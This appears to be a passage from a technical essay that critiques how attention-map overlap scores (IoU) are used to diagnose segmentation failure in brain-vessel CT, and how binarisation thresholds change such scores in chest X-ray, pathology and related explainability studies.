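The size of the drop in IoU also depends on the method. With the same network and the same two datasets, the IoU fell from source to target by 46% with Seg-Grad-CAM, 66% with the 2×2 window and 78% with the 1×1 window.

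### Both overlaps on both datasets

These are the IoU values for the 1×1 window at all three thresholds:

| τ | Map–truth, source | Map–truth, target | Map–prediction, source | Map–prediction, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.055 | 0.226 | 0.091 |
| 0.3 | 0.467 | 0.102 | 0.522 | 0.282 |
| 0.4 | 0.414 | 0.100 | 0.478 | 0.349 |

Abuzeid and colleagues base their conclusions on τ = 0.3, which they say gave the best F1. At that value, the map–truth overlap fell by 78%, from 0.467 to 0.102, and the map–prediction overlap fell by 46%, from 0.522 to 0.282. The gap between the two scores grew from 0.055 to 0.181.

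The source figures may describe a single scan. Abuzeid and colleagues do not give the number of scans, but their slice-by-slice analysis covers 64 source slices with vessels. The percentages of good, bad and empty source slices fit a total of 217 slices. At 1.114 mm each, these would cover about 24 cm, a plausible length for one angiogram. A similar calculation gives about 1,300 target slices, perhaps from about six scans.

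The F1 scores also suggest that the source results come from one scan and the target results from several. On source data, they equal 2·IoU/(1 + IoU) at every threshold, as they must for a single pair of regions. On target data, they are slightly lower than that formula gives, as happens when averaging over several scans. If Abuzeid and colleagues treated both datasets alike, they compared one source patient with a few target patients, and another source patient could have given quite different scores.

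The same tables give a rough idea of how the segmentation failed. The ratios of recall to precision for the two masks suggest that, on target data, the predicted mask was within about 10% of the true mask's size. With a Dice of 0.29, the network must then have missed about 70% of the annotated vessel pixels and placed about 70% of its own labels outside them. The different labelling rules can't account for all of this, because a network that merely followed the RSNA rules would label too much but still find most of the vessels that TopCoW includes.

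### The rule for reading the two scores

Abuzeid and colleagues interpret two low scores as a diffuse map, and a low map–truth overlap with a moderate map–prediction overlap as a spurious correlation. They don't define "low", "moderate" and "high" numerically, but they treat 0.467 and 0.522 as two high scores, and 0.102 and 0.282 as a low and a moderate one. At τ = 0.2, the target scores are 0.055 and 0.091, which look more like two low scores, so the diagnosis for the same network and scans would change from a spurious correlation to a diffuse map. The rule also omits the case where the map covers the vessels but the prediction lies elsewhere.

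They conclude from the pattern at τ = 0.3 that the U-Mamba had learned spurious correlations specific to the RSNA data, for example with background noise and slice-thickness artefacts. They call this proof, but they did not add noise to the source scans or resample the target scans to thicker slices to see whether the predictions changed. The only evidence for the link to those two features is therefore the scores and the dataset statistics.

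### Slice by slice

Abuzeid and colleagues then sorted the slices by whether the segmentation was good and whether the map was good. They judged the map by an F1 score. We can tell from the low target values that this score measures the map's overlap with the true mask.

| Segmentation and map | Source slices | Target slices | Mean Dice, source / target | Mean map F1, source / target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
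| Both good | 48 (75.0%) | 17 (2.6%) | 0.91 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.48 |
| Good segmentation, bad map | 6 (9.4%) | 9 (1.4%) | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.11 / 0.24 |
| Bad segmentation, good map | 0 | 20 (3.1%) | – / 0.49 | – / 0.45 |
| Both bad | 10 (15.6%) | 606 (92.9%) | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.13 / 0.03 |

The percentages are less precise than they look, because the source column covers only 64 slices and the target column 652. If the 64 slices are neighbours from one scan, they are also far from independent, since the same artery runs through many of them. The paper doesn't define "good" for either score. The segmentation cut-off must be below the 0.65 used in the earlier grading, because 26 target slices pass here and only about 12 had a Dice above 0.65.

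Abuzeid and colleagues take the 606 slices in the bottom row as confirmation of spurious correlation. But the table omits the overlap between map and prediction, which their own rule requires to distinguish a diffuse map from one that follows a wrong prediction, so the row combines both kinds of slice. It may also include slices where the network labelled vessels but the annotators had marked none. In those slices, the Dice and the map's F1 are both zero, whatever the map highlights.

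For the 20 target slices with a good map and a bad segmentation, the paper suggests that the network attended to the right place but a problem in the decoder kept it from outlining the vessel. That is possible, but five of the seven layers used to produce the map are also in the decoder. These slices also differ little from the 17 in the top row. Their mean map F1 is 0.45 against 0.48, and their mean Dice is 0.49 against 0.65, so a slightly lower cut-off might have moved many of them into that row.

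The six source slices with a good segmentation and a bad map are harder to reconcile with the rule. They were among 54 well-segmented source slices, yet their map–truth F1 would have counted as a sign of failure on the target data. The network labelled mostly the right pixels, on the kind of data it had trained on, but the map for those pixels largely missed the vessels. Abuzeid and colleagues describe the maps as diffuse and suggest "implicit feature learning", but don't explain what that would involve. The scaling of the map could also be responsible. If they divided by the highest value in the whole scan, a slice with weaker scores would have few pixels above τ, even if the map ranked its pixels correctly by importance.

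## What the brain-vessel scores can show about the cause of failure

Abuzeid and colleagues have good evidence that their network failed on the TopCoW scans and that its attention maps moved off the annotated vessels. At τ = 0.3, 33% of the highlighted pixels lay outside the vessels on source data, compared with 86% on target data. They also claim that the network failed because it had learned spurious correlations. They base this on the target map overlapping more with the predicted mask than with the true mask, but a map that contains no information about how the network works can produce the same pattern.

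### A copy of the predicted mask

If we replaced the attention map with a copy of the predicted mask, the map–truth overlap would equal the IoU of the segmentation. Since IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice), the U-Mamba's Dice of 0.860 on source data corresponds to an IoU of 0.755, and its Dice of 0.290 on target data to an IoU of 0.170.

On target data, the copy would therefore score 0.170 against the true mask and 1 against the predicted mask. Abuzeid and colleagues attribute a less extreme form of this pattern to spurious correlation, but the copy would show it whether the network had relied on noise, on bone or on vessels that it outlined badly.

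The real map is not a copy, but its map–truth overlap fell by almost the same proportion as the copy's:

| Map | Map–truth IoU, source | Map–truth IoU, target | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the predicted mask | 0.755 | 0.170 | 78% |
| Attention map, τ = 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.055 | 76% |
| Attention map, τ = 0.3 | 0.467 | 0.102 | 78% |
| Attention map, τ = 0.4 | 0.414 | 0.100 | 76% |

If the map tends to follow the prediction, one would expect the loss of segmentation accuracy alone to produce roughly the 78% fall that Abuzeid and colleagues report. Scores fell less for the two methods they rejected, but those methods produced coarser maps that looked less like the predicted mask.

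A rough calculation from the precision values gives a similar result. At τ = 0.4 on target data, 68% of the highlighted pixels lay inside the predicted mask, and a little under 30% of the predicted pixels were on annotated vessels. If the highlighted pixels inside the predicted mask were a random sample of that mask, the ones on vessels would make up about 20% of all highlighted pixels. The measured share of highlighted pixels on vessels was 22%.

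The overlap between the map and the prediction is more informative here, because a copy of the predicted mask would have stayed at 1, while the real map fell from 0.522 on source data to 0.282 on target data. The ratio of recall to precision shows that the highlighted region was about the same size as the predicted mask on source data and about twice its size on target data, so the map became more diffuse on the new scans. This may mean that the network's evidence was less concentrated, but the scaling of the map could also contribute, because a weaker peak lets more of the surrounding pixels exceed a threshold set as a fraction of that peak.

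The results at τ = 0.2 also count against the claim that the network's attention "abandoned true anatomical features". The map covered 58% of the annotated vessel pixels on target data, although the network labelled only about 30% of them. Roughly a quarter or more of the vessel pixels therefore scored above the threshold on the map but were not part of the prediction. Some of this coverage is due to chance, because the highlighted region was about ten times as large as the vessels. But arteries fill well under 1% of a head scan, so a random region of that size would cover less than a tenth of them. The explanation may instead be that many predictions lay close to real vessels and the broad map around them covered the vessels too, or that the network responded to the vessels too weakly to label them.

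### The limit on the gap

Abuzeid and colleagues also point to the gap between the two overlaps, which grew from 0.055 to 0.181. The limit on that gap, 1 minus the segmentation IoU, comes from the triangle inequality for 1 − IoU, which mathematicians call the Jaccard distance. The distance between two sets is never greater than the distance by way of a third. Write A for the highlighted pixels, P for the predicted mask and T for the true mask. Going from A to T by way of P gives

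$$1-\mathrm{IoU}(A,T)\le \big[1-\mathrm{IoU}(A,P)\big]+\big[1-\mathrm{IoU}(P,T)\big]$$

which one can rearrange as

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,P)-\mathrm{IoU}(A,T)\le 1-\mathrm{IoU}(P,T)$$

Swapping P and T shows that the same limit applies when the map–truth overlap is the higher of the two.

Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, gives a short proof that needs little more than counting. It starts from the inequality

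$$|A\cap P|\,|T\cup P|+|T\cap P|\,|A\cup P|\le |P|\,\big(|A|+|T|\big)$$

This holds because |T∪P| equals |P| + |T| − |T∩P| and |A∩P| cannot exceed |P|, so the first product is at most |P| times (|A∩P| + |T| − |T∩P|). Likewise, the second product is at most |P| times (|T∩P| + |A| − |A∩P|). Adding the two bounds cancels the intersections.

Dividing the left side by |A∪P| |T∪P| turns it into IoU(A,P) + IoU(P,T). For any two sets, the product of their sizes is at least the size of their intersection times the size of their union. The intersection of A∪P and T∪P contains P, and their union contains A∪T, so the divisor is at least |P| |A∪T|. Therefore

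$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,P)+\mathrm{IoU}(P,T)\le\frac{|A|+|T|}{|A\cup T|}=1+\mathrm{IoU}(A,T)$$

which is the triangle inequality in another form.

For the U-Mamba, the limit is about 0.245 on source data and 0.830 on target data. The observed gaps are 0.055 and 0.181, both about 22% of the limit. Both the gap and the limit more than tripled from source to target. The exact match in percentages is partly luck, since they are 26% and 30% at τ = 0.4, and 0.3% and 4% at τ = 0.2. Still, a wider gap partly reflects the lower Dice score, and it can appear without any change in the features that the network uses.

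These comparisons are approximate because the published figures are aggregates, while the limit strictly applies to one pair of masks at a time. Averaging over scans matters little. IoU is a convex function of Dice, so the mean IoU is at least as high as the IoU calculated from the mean Dice, and 0.830 is still a valid limit on the mean gap. A bigger problem is that the Dice scores and the overlaps may not cover the same scans, especially on source data, where the overlaps may come from a single scan.

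The limit would still apply without the threshold. Kosub notes that the inequality also holds for graded values if IoU is defined as the sum of the pixel-by-pixel minima divided by the sum of the maxima.

### A map built from the prediction

The overlap between the attention map and the predicted mask is partly circular because the gradients are computed from that mask. The evidence for a pixel's label often lies at or near that pixel, so some of the overlap results from the calculation and does not show that the network is consistent.

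The circularity is only partial. At τ = 0.3 on target data, two-thirds of the highlighted pixels lay outside the predicted mask, which could not happen if the calculation reproduced the mask. Most of the highlights outside the mask probably come from layers further from the output.

The choice of layers therefore matters. In their original experiments, Hasany and colleagues took all the maps from the bottleneck, the layer between the encoder and decoder, but they let users choose the layer. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) reports that class-activation maps from the final decoder layers of a U-Net were uninformative because the features there were sparse and varied little. Abuzeid and colleagues did not publish the overlap for each of their seven layers, so we cannot tell from their results how much the final layers contributed.

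A simple control would measure the circularity by adding up the vessel scores over another patient's predicted mask, laid over the same scan, and computing a new map. If the new map overlapped with the borrowed mask about as well as the original map did with the scan's own predicted mask, the overlap would mostly reflect the choice of region. Adding up the scores over the true mask would also show which parts of the scan raised or failed to raise the vessel score where the network missed a vessel.

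Abuzeid and colleagues chose the mapping method that overlapped most with the vessels on source data, so its high source score is unsurprising. Its lead over the other two methods was too large to be due to chance, but the score is still weak evidence that the network relied on the vessels, even on familiar scans. This also makes the contrast with the target scans somewhat less informative.

### Real vessels without labels

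The RSNA masks follow several arteries further than the TopCoW masks do, so a network could produce a gap between the two scores without making any anatomical mistake. Suppose a network labels every artery correctly by the RSNA rules, and half of the artery pixels it finds in a TopCoW scan do not count as artery under the TopCoW rules. An attention map that highlights exactly the pixels the network labeled as artery would have a map–prediction overlap of 1 and a map–truth overlap of 0.5. This gap would be nearly three times the one in the study.

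In principle, all the U-Mamba's false positives could be on real arteries that TopCoW leaves unlabelled, but the labelling rules cannot explain the vessels the model missed. Ordinary disagreement between annotators is also far too small to explain the result. When two annotators labelled the same five TopCoW CT scans, Yang and colleagues found a mean Dice of 0.95 between their vessel masks.

Some false positives could instead be on veins or bone. Yang and colleagues suggest that CT scores in their challenge may have been lower than MR scores because these structures are visible near the Circle of Willis on CT. A vein full of contrast dye looks much like an artery, and confusing the two is a different failure from relying on scanner noise. Abuzeid and colleagues could have checked for this by having a radiologist sort a sample of the false positives into unlabelled arteries, veins, bone and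 places with no visible structure.

Researchers could also make the labels more similar. TopCoW supplies a box around the Circle of Willis with each scan, and scoring only inside it would exclude many of the more distant arteries. For the source data, Correia de Verdier and colleagues provide separate labels for 13 arterial locations, so researchers could edit the training masks to remove the part of the carotid that runs through bone. The labels still wouldn't match completely, because one of the 13 combines the vertebral and cerebellar arteries, which TopCoW leaves out, with the posterior cerebral arteries and most of the basilar artery, which it includes.

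### Whether noise can be a shortcut

Background noise and slice thickness are unlikely sources of a spurious correlation in a segmentation network. A spurious feature has to predict the label in the training data, and here the label differs from pixel to pixel. Noise and slice thickness affect vessel and background pixels alike, so on their own they give the network little information about which pixels are vessel.

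Noise in the new scans can ruin a segmentation even when the network uses the right feature, because it can hide the edges of thin vessels. The network might also have learned a subtler shortcut, such as treating smooth, bright patches as vessels, and then failed to recognise vessels in grainier images. The two overlap scores could look the same in both cases.

Attention maps are also poorly suited to features that are spread over the whole image. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on artefacts planted in the training images, then tested whether explanations could reveal the artefact to someone who did not know what it was. The methods they tried were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could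 also wrongly indicate that a model relied on an artefact. This result is a particular concern for the brain-vessel diagnosis because thicker slices blur a scan along one axis.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion about some explanation methods. It compares explanations from models with and without a spurious signal, which requires a second model known to be free of that signal. Abuzeid and colleagues had only one network, so they had no such comparison.

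Their rule could also miss a real shortcut. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* (2023) describes a network that used a hurdle to segment a horse. A map that correctly highlighted the hurdle would overlap little with either the predicted or the true horse mask. Both scores would be low, so the rule would classify the map as diffuse even if the highlight was small and sharp.

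### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most direct way to test whether noise caused the failure is to add noise to the source scans and run the same network again. Because the variances of independent noise add, matching the target scans would take added noise with a standard deviation of √(7.96² − 2.37²), or about 7.6 HU. If the Dice score stayed near 0.86, noise alone could not explain the failure. If it fell to around 0.29, noise would be enough to cause a failure of that size. The added noise should have the texture of real CT noise, because noise that is independent in every pixel may be easier for a network to smooth away.

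Even a large drop in the scores would not show that the network had used noise as a shortcut. One way to test this would be to add noise only to patches without vessels. If the network started to label vessels there, it would be treating noise as evidence of a vessel. If noise only made it miss real vessels, the simpler explanation would be that it could no longer detect them.

To test the effect of slice thickness, one could average neighbouring target slices until they match the source thickness of 1.114 mm. This would also reduce the noise by about 20% if the noise in neighbouring slices is independent, so one would have to add noise back to isolate the effect of thickness. Some indirect evidence already suggests that thinner slices need not be a problem. Yang and colleagues report that the German and Chinese CT scans on which the best challenge entries did well had much thinner slices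 than the TopCoW scans. However, those networks may have been more robust than the U-Mamba.

Abuzeid and colleagues did not measure every difference between the datasets. Yang and colleagues masked out the face in the TopCoW scans and cropped them to the braincase, while the RSNA scans include varying amounts of the neck. Cropping the RSNA scans in the same way would be an easy way to test the effect of this difference. The RSNA files also include scanner information, so a model could be trained without one manufacturer's scans and then tested on them. That would change the scanner but keep the labelling rules, although the small number of masks would make the result imprecise.

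One failure in the TopCoW challenge has a more convincing explanation. One of the best MR entries lost accuracy on scans from Hammersmith Hospital in the UK, while the others did not. Its developers had cut off brightness values outside the range 0 to 700 when preparing their training data, and many of the Hammersmith scans were much brighter than that. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to this step. The entries also differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it identifies a specific cause that researchers could test by changing one setting.

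Other methods could help explain individual errors. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) expands an object's mask until the region is sufficient for the network to segment the object, then refines the region by optimisation. For a false vessel in a TopCoW scan, this might show that the network needed the edge of a nearby bone. Grid saliency, by Hoyer and colleagues, could serve a similar purpose. Neither method would show whether the network responded to the region's brightness, shape or texture, so one would still have to change these properties separately.

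Retraining would be the most useful test in practice. One could retrain the U-Mamba on the same source scans with randomly varied noise and slice thickness, and compare it with a network trained without these variations. A large improvement on TopCoW would be good evidence that the original network was too sensitive to noise and slice thickness, and users would also get a better network.

### New scans without true masks

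A hospital that tries a network on its own scans usually has no true masks, so it can compute only the map–prediction overlap. A map–prediction overlap of 0.282 is compatible with any map–truth overlap from 0 to 1, because the true vessels could coincide with the highlighted region or lie entirely outside it. The hospital cannot use the limit on the gap to narrow this range, because calculating the limit requires the true mask.

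*DeCoDrift* (2026), a paper on segmentation with foundation models, uses similar overlap scores for the attention inside a decoder. It describes agreement between attention and prediction as a useful check of self-consistency, but warns that the check cannot detect when both have drifted to the wrong object. It also warns that low overlap between attention and the true mask does not prove that the segmentation failed, because the score can be modest even when the segmentation is good.

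A drop in map–prediction overlap might still serve as a warning. In the brain-vessel study, the overlap fell by 60%, 46% and 27% at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At the highest threshold, the fall from 0.478 on the source data to 0.349 on the target data does not look alarming, even though the segmentation had collapsed. Choosing a threshold and an alarm level would require many datasets on which the network's accuracy is known, including some on which it works well.

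The hospital could instead pay experts to annotate a small sample of its scans. It could then compute the map–truth overlap, but also the Dice score, which measures the failure directly. The attention map would then be worth the extra work only if it helped to find the cause.

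## Chest X-ray findings: how the binarisation threshold changes the score

Even a hospital that pays for annotations has to use a threshold to turn each heatmap into a region before it can measure overlap. In 2021, researchers at Stanford University built a benchmark to test how well attention maps locate findings in chest X-rays. They compared the maps with radiologists' outlines and checked whether another way of choosing the threshold would have changed their conclusions.

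### Maps and radiologists

The classifiers learned from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Each X-ray has labels for the whole image, such as "enlarged heart" or "fluid around the lung", but no outlines of the findings. For the test, two radiologists drew true masks for ten findings on a separate set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings, and the overlap between their outlines and the true masks was the human benchmark.

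Such a benchmark is useful because many findings have no sharp edges. The radiologists' highest mean IoU was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. An IoU that would be poor for a traffic sign may therefore be normal for a shadow in a lung.

Of the seven explanation methods, Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network generally located the findings best. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% below the human benchmark. Its hit rate in the pointing game (the share of maps whose highest-valued pixel lies in the true mask) was 29% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for IoU and 66% for hit rate.

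Accurate classification did not guarantee an accurate map. For support devices such as tubes, wires and pacemakers, the network had an AUROC of 0.969, so it ranked a random X-ray with a device above a random one without a device 97% of the time. But its maps for these devices had a mean IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355. The Grad-CAM maps here have about 14 by 14 cells, stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers roughly 3 cm of the chest. Many tubes and wires are less than 1 cm wide.

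For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the maps' IoU was 128% higher than the radiologists'. The maps also had a significantly higher IoU for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Their hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding. This may be because radiologists agree on where consolidation is but not on how far it extends, and a broad map happens to fit the size of the true masks better.

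The researchers scored only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so that classification errors would not lower the maps' scores. This is reasonable for comparing explanation methods but would be a poor choice for studying a distribution shift. It would exclude the X-rays on which the network fails, and the maps for the rest could still be good even if the network had become much worse.

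### Otsu's method

The Stanford researchers mainly used Otsu's method, which chooses a threshold from the map's scores alone. It tries every possible cut-off t and splits the pixels into a lower and an upper group. Write w<sub>0</sub> and w<sub>1</sub> for the groups' shares of the pixels, and μ<sub>0</sub> and μ<sub>1</sub> for their mean scores. The method picks the cut-off that maximises the variance between the groups:

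$$\sigma_B^2(t)=w_0\,w_1\,(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2$$

This is the same as making the scores within each group as similar as possible, because the variance between groups and the variance within them add up to a fixed total.

Otsu's method tends to avoid very small highlights because the product w<sub>0</sub>w<sub>1</sub> is largest when the groups are equal in size. Suppose a map of 100 pixels has five with a score of 1, 25 with scores near 0.4, and 70 with scores near 0. Separating the top five from the rest gives a between-group variance of about 0.038. Separating the top 30 gives 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5², or about 0.053, so the method highlights all 30.

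As a check, the researchers also tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 on a separate validation set and kept the one with the highest mean IoU for each finding. They found no statistically significant difference between this method and Otsu's when comparing the results with the human benchmark. Their main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on Otsu's method, but the check covers only two sensible rules, and a poorly chosen one could still have changed the scores a lot.

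The regions depended on smoothing as well as the threshold. Some methods produce speckled maps, so the researchers smoothed these before computing IoU, using filters 50 to 100 pixels wide that they had tuned on the validation set. They did not smooth the maps for hit rate, which uses only the highest pixel.

A second cut-off, on the predicted probability, affected another of their results. To study whether maps are better when the network is more confident, they included misclassified X-rays and emptied the map whenever the predicted probability was below the cut-off. Confidence and IoU had a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. Some of this correlation comes from the procedure itself, because an empty map has an IoU of zero and only low-confidence predictions were given empty maps.

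### The size limit

The Stanford researchers noticed that the highlighted regions tended to be much larger than the radiologists' outlines. In their regressions, IoU rose with the size of the finding and fell when its shape was elongated or irregular. Part of the size effect follows from the definition of IoU.

Two regions cannot share more pixels than the smaller one contains, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one. For a highlighted region A and a mask M, therefore,

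$$\mathrm{IoU}\le\frac{\min(|A|,|M|)}{\max(|A|,|M|)}$$

A map four times the size of a lesion cannot have an IoU above 0.25, however well placed it is, and neither can a map a quarter of the lesion's size. The IoU reaches this limit when the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one.

One can work out this limit even if a paper doesn't report the areas, because recall divided by precision gives |A|/|M|.

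### One map under different rules

In the 100-pixel map, suppose the lesion covers ten pixels: the five bright ones and five of the 25 paler ones, spread evenly through their ranking. The IoU then depends on how one chooses the highlighted region:

| Rule | Pixels highlighted | Pixels shared with the lesion | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed τ = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Top 5% of pixels | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
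| Same area as the true mask | 10 | 6 | 0.43 |
| Top 20% of pixels | 20 | 8 | 0.36 |
| Fixed τ = 0.3 | 30 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Otsu's method | 30 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Above the median | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |

The best threshold for this image would also give an IoU of 0.50. Averaging the IoU over all values of τ from 0 to 1 gives about 0.43.

A fixed τ needs no true mask, but when a map is scaled to a peak of 1, the region τ highlights depends heavily on the highest pixel. If that pixel's score doubled, scaling would halve all the others, and τ = 0.3 would highlight five pixels instead of 30. Otsu's method would still highlight 30. A few extreme pixels in the maps for a new hospital's scans could therefore change the IoU at a fixed τ, even if the other pixels had the same scores before scaling.

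Highlighting a fixed share of the image avoids this problem, but the share may not match the size of the finding. The median rule highlights half the image, so a finding that covers 5% of it cannot score above 0.10. Highlighting the top 20% raises that limit to 0.25. These rules also hide whether a map has become more diffuse, because a sharp peak and a gentle slope produce regions of the same size.

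In *SegX*, Zhang, Zhu and Luo (2025) highlighted the top 5% of pixels in maps for skin photographs and chest X-rays. They then used a segmentation network to outline the clinically relevant area and deleted any highlights outside it. For Grad-CAM maps of a DenseNet on the skin images, this raised the mean IoU only from 0.176 to 0.188. If the segmentation network was accurate, the remaining highlights were almost all on the lesion, and the score stayed low because they covered little of it. Deleting the other highlights makes the map look more plausible without changing how the classifier works.

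Zhang and colleagues also averaged IoU over all thresholds, which they call the area under the IoU–threshold curve. This removes the need to choose a threshold but gives thresholds that nobody would use the same weight as sensible ones. A map can score 1 on this measure only if it is already a binary copy of the mask.

Both scores were tested as warnings of wrong predictions, using the overlap between the attention map and the segmentation network's outline. For a ResNet on chest X-rays, the top-5% score with Grad-CAM was 0.079 for correct predictions and 0.072 for wrong ones, while the averaged score was 0.061 and 0.014. With SHAP, a method that divides credit for a prediction among the pixels, the pattern was reversed: the top-5% score was 0.055 and 0.010, while the averaged score was 0.079 and 0.071. The top-5% results for the two methods were probably swapped in the table, since swapping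 them back makes the two scores agree closely, as they do in most other rows. If the printed values are correct, the threshold rule decides which explanation method gives a useful warning.

### Rules that use the true mask

In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) highlighted the L positions with the highest scores, where L is the number of positions in the true region. They wanted IoU to measure whether the highlights are in the right place, without the size of the region affecting the result. They worked with electrical signals, but the same rule works for pixels, and researchers have also used it to compare chest X-rays from different hospitals.

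When the areas are equal, precision, recall and F1 all equal the same number s, and IoU is s / (2 − s). The rule uses the size of the true region but not its location. This leaks little information when comparing explanation methods on annotated data, but the rule needs a true mask for each new patient. It also doesn't work when the finding is absent, which is why Chen and colleagues left undisturbed signals out of their overlap scores.

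Another problem is that large regions inflate the IoU. If the true region covers a share *a* of the image, and *a* is more than half, any region of the same size has an IoU with it of at least 2*a* − 1. A random map of the same size would therefore score at least 0.80 on a lesion that fills 90% of the image. In the electrical data, eight of the 15 types of disturbance covered most of the signal, and almost every method had an IoU of about 0.997 on them. Chen and colleagues therefore also reported averages for the other seven types alone.

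The comparison also includes a score that needs no threshold, which is the sum of the map's values inside the true region divided by the sum of all its values. In the 100-pixel example, this is about 7 / 15, or 0.47, whereas a uniform map would get 0.10. Unlike the area-matched IoU, this score falls when a map spreads beyond the lesion, even if the ranking of the pixels stays the same.

*Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (Nguezet, Fute and colleagues, 2026), a brain-tumour study, relies much more on the true mask. It tried cut-offs from the 70th to the 97th percentile on every test image and kept the one with the highest Dice against that image's true mask. The chosen percentiles ranged from 71 to 96. It then removed small specks and filled gaps. Grad-CAM++ had a mean Dice of 0.384 and a mean IoU of 0.259, compared with 0.248 and 0.157 for Grad-CAM.

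Nguezet and colleagues trained their networks on true masks as well as tumour labels, and they needed another true mask to choose the cut-off for each test image. A hospital therefore cannot use these figures to judge how well the method would outline tumours in new patients. The paper nevertheless recommends outlining tumours from attention maps where annotated masks are scarce, because this needs no additional segmentation training data. Nguezet and colleagues also passed the resulting regions to language models that wrote diagnostic reports, so information from the true masks could end up in the reports.

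The results are more useful as an estimate of the best score thresholding can achieve. Apart from the clean-up step, no other cut-off in that range would have given a higher Dice on any image, so a mean of 0.384 suggests that the maps outline the tumours poorly. Some of the shortfall may come from the range itself. A cut-off at the 97th percentile still highlights about 3% of the image, so a tumour that covers 1% could not have an IoU above about 0.33 before the clean-up.

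### When the ranking survives but the scores move

Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, used Otsu's method and repeated the comparison at two fixed thresholds. The images are small patches of lymph-node tissue, some of which contain breast cancer that has spread. The mean IoU with pathologists' outlines, for a network called EfficientNetB3, was:

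| Method | τ = 0.3 | Otsu's method | τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

LIME hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. The two versions divide the image into parts differently.

The methods rank in the same order in every column, which Costa da Silva takes as evidence that the differences reflect the quality of the maps. It is good evidence that switching between these three thresholds would not change the choice of method. But each method's score fell by 0.11 to 0.13 between τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst methods. Grad-CAM, the worst method, scored higher at 0.3 than averaged LIME did at 0.7. Comparing IoU values from two papers that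 use different thresholds could therefore give the wrong ranking.

The constant order could also partly reflect how much tissue each method highlights. If the tumours are large, a method that consistently highlights more tissue may have a higher IoU at every threshold. Costa da Silva reports neither the highlighted areas nor the score for highlighting the whole patch, which could be high because the tumour fills some patches entirely.

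Costa da Silva excluded misclassified patches and patches with less than 5% of their pixels above Otsu's threshold. The second exclusion can favour methods that sometimes produce very small highlights, since these highlights would often have had a low IoU. The number of excluded patches is unclear. The networks missed between 5% and 9% of the tumour patches in the full test set, yet the results for every network refer to the same 2,847 annotated patches.

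Costa da Silva reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between classification accuracy, measured by AUROC, and IoU across 15 combinations of explanation method and network. This figure needs correcting, because the published IoU values give only about 0.50. For each explanation method, the more accurate networks had higher IoU, but three networks are too few to show that better classifiers generally produce better maps.

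### The brain-vessel maps had different sizes

The size limit also changes how one should read the scores that Abuzeid and colleagues reported for brain vessels. They used the same τ on source and target scans, but it did not highlight regions of the same relative size. The sizes below come from dividing recall by precision:

| τ | Source: map area / true area | Source: IoU limit | Source: IoU | Target: map area / true area | Target: IoU limit | Target: IoU |
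|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.29 | 0.225 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.467 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 0.102 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.414 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.100 |

These sizes and limits are approximate because the target scores appear to be averages over several scans, and dividing average recall by average precision does not give the exact average size.

At τ = 0.2, the target map could have scored at most about 0.10, even if it had covered every annotated vessel. This limit is less than half the source score of 0.225, so most of the fall to 0.055 was unavoidable once the map had become so large. At τ = 0.3, the limit also fell by about half.

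The source scores show that IoU can mislead in the other direction. At τ = 0.4, the IoU of 0.414 is close to 0.45, the limit for a highlighted region of that size, which implies that more than 90% of the highlighted pixels were on vessels. At τ = 0.3, only 67% were, yet the IoU was higher because the highlighted region was nearly the same size as the vessels. Choosing the τ with the best F1, as Abuzeid and colleagues did, therefore favours a threshold at which the sizes match. The chosen τ matched them well on the source data but highlighted more than twice the vessels' area on the target data.

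A fairer comparison uses maps of similar size relative to the true mask. The source map at τ = 0.3 covers 0.9 times the true area, and the target map at τ = 0.4 covers 0.7 times. IoU falls by 79% between them, from 0.467 to 0.100. Size alone cannot explain this fall, so the attention does move away from the annotated vessels.

The gap between the two overlaps is less stable. On target data, the map–prediction overlap exceeded the map–truth overlap by 0.04 at τ = 0.2, by 0.18 at τ = 0.3 and by 0.25 at τ = 0.4. The predicted and true masks had nearly the same size, and at τ = 0.2 the map was so large that neither overlap, and therefore the gap, could be much above 0.10. Even a network that relied entirely on the wrong features would have produced two low scores with a map that large. At τ = 0.4, the map was small enough for a large gap to appear.

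Abuzeid and colleagues could reduce this problem by choosing a threshold for each scan that gives the highlighted region the same area as the predicted mask. This needs no annotations, and both overlaps would then use a region of known size. It would not help if the network predicts no vessels in a scan, and on other data the predicted mask could be much larger or smaller than the true one. Reporting the highlighted area next to each overlap would make such cases easy to spot.

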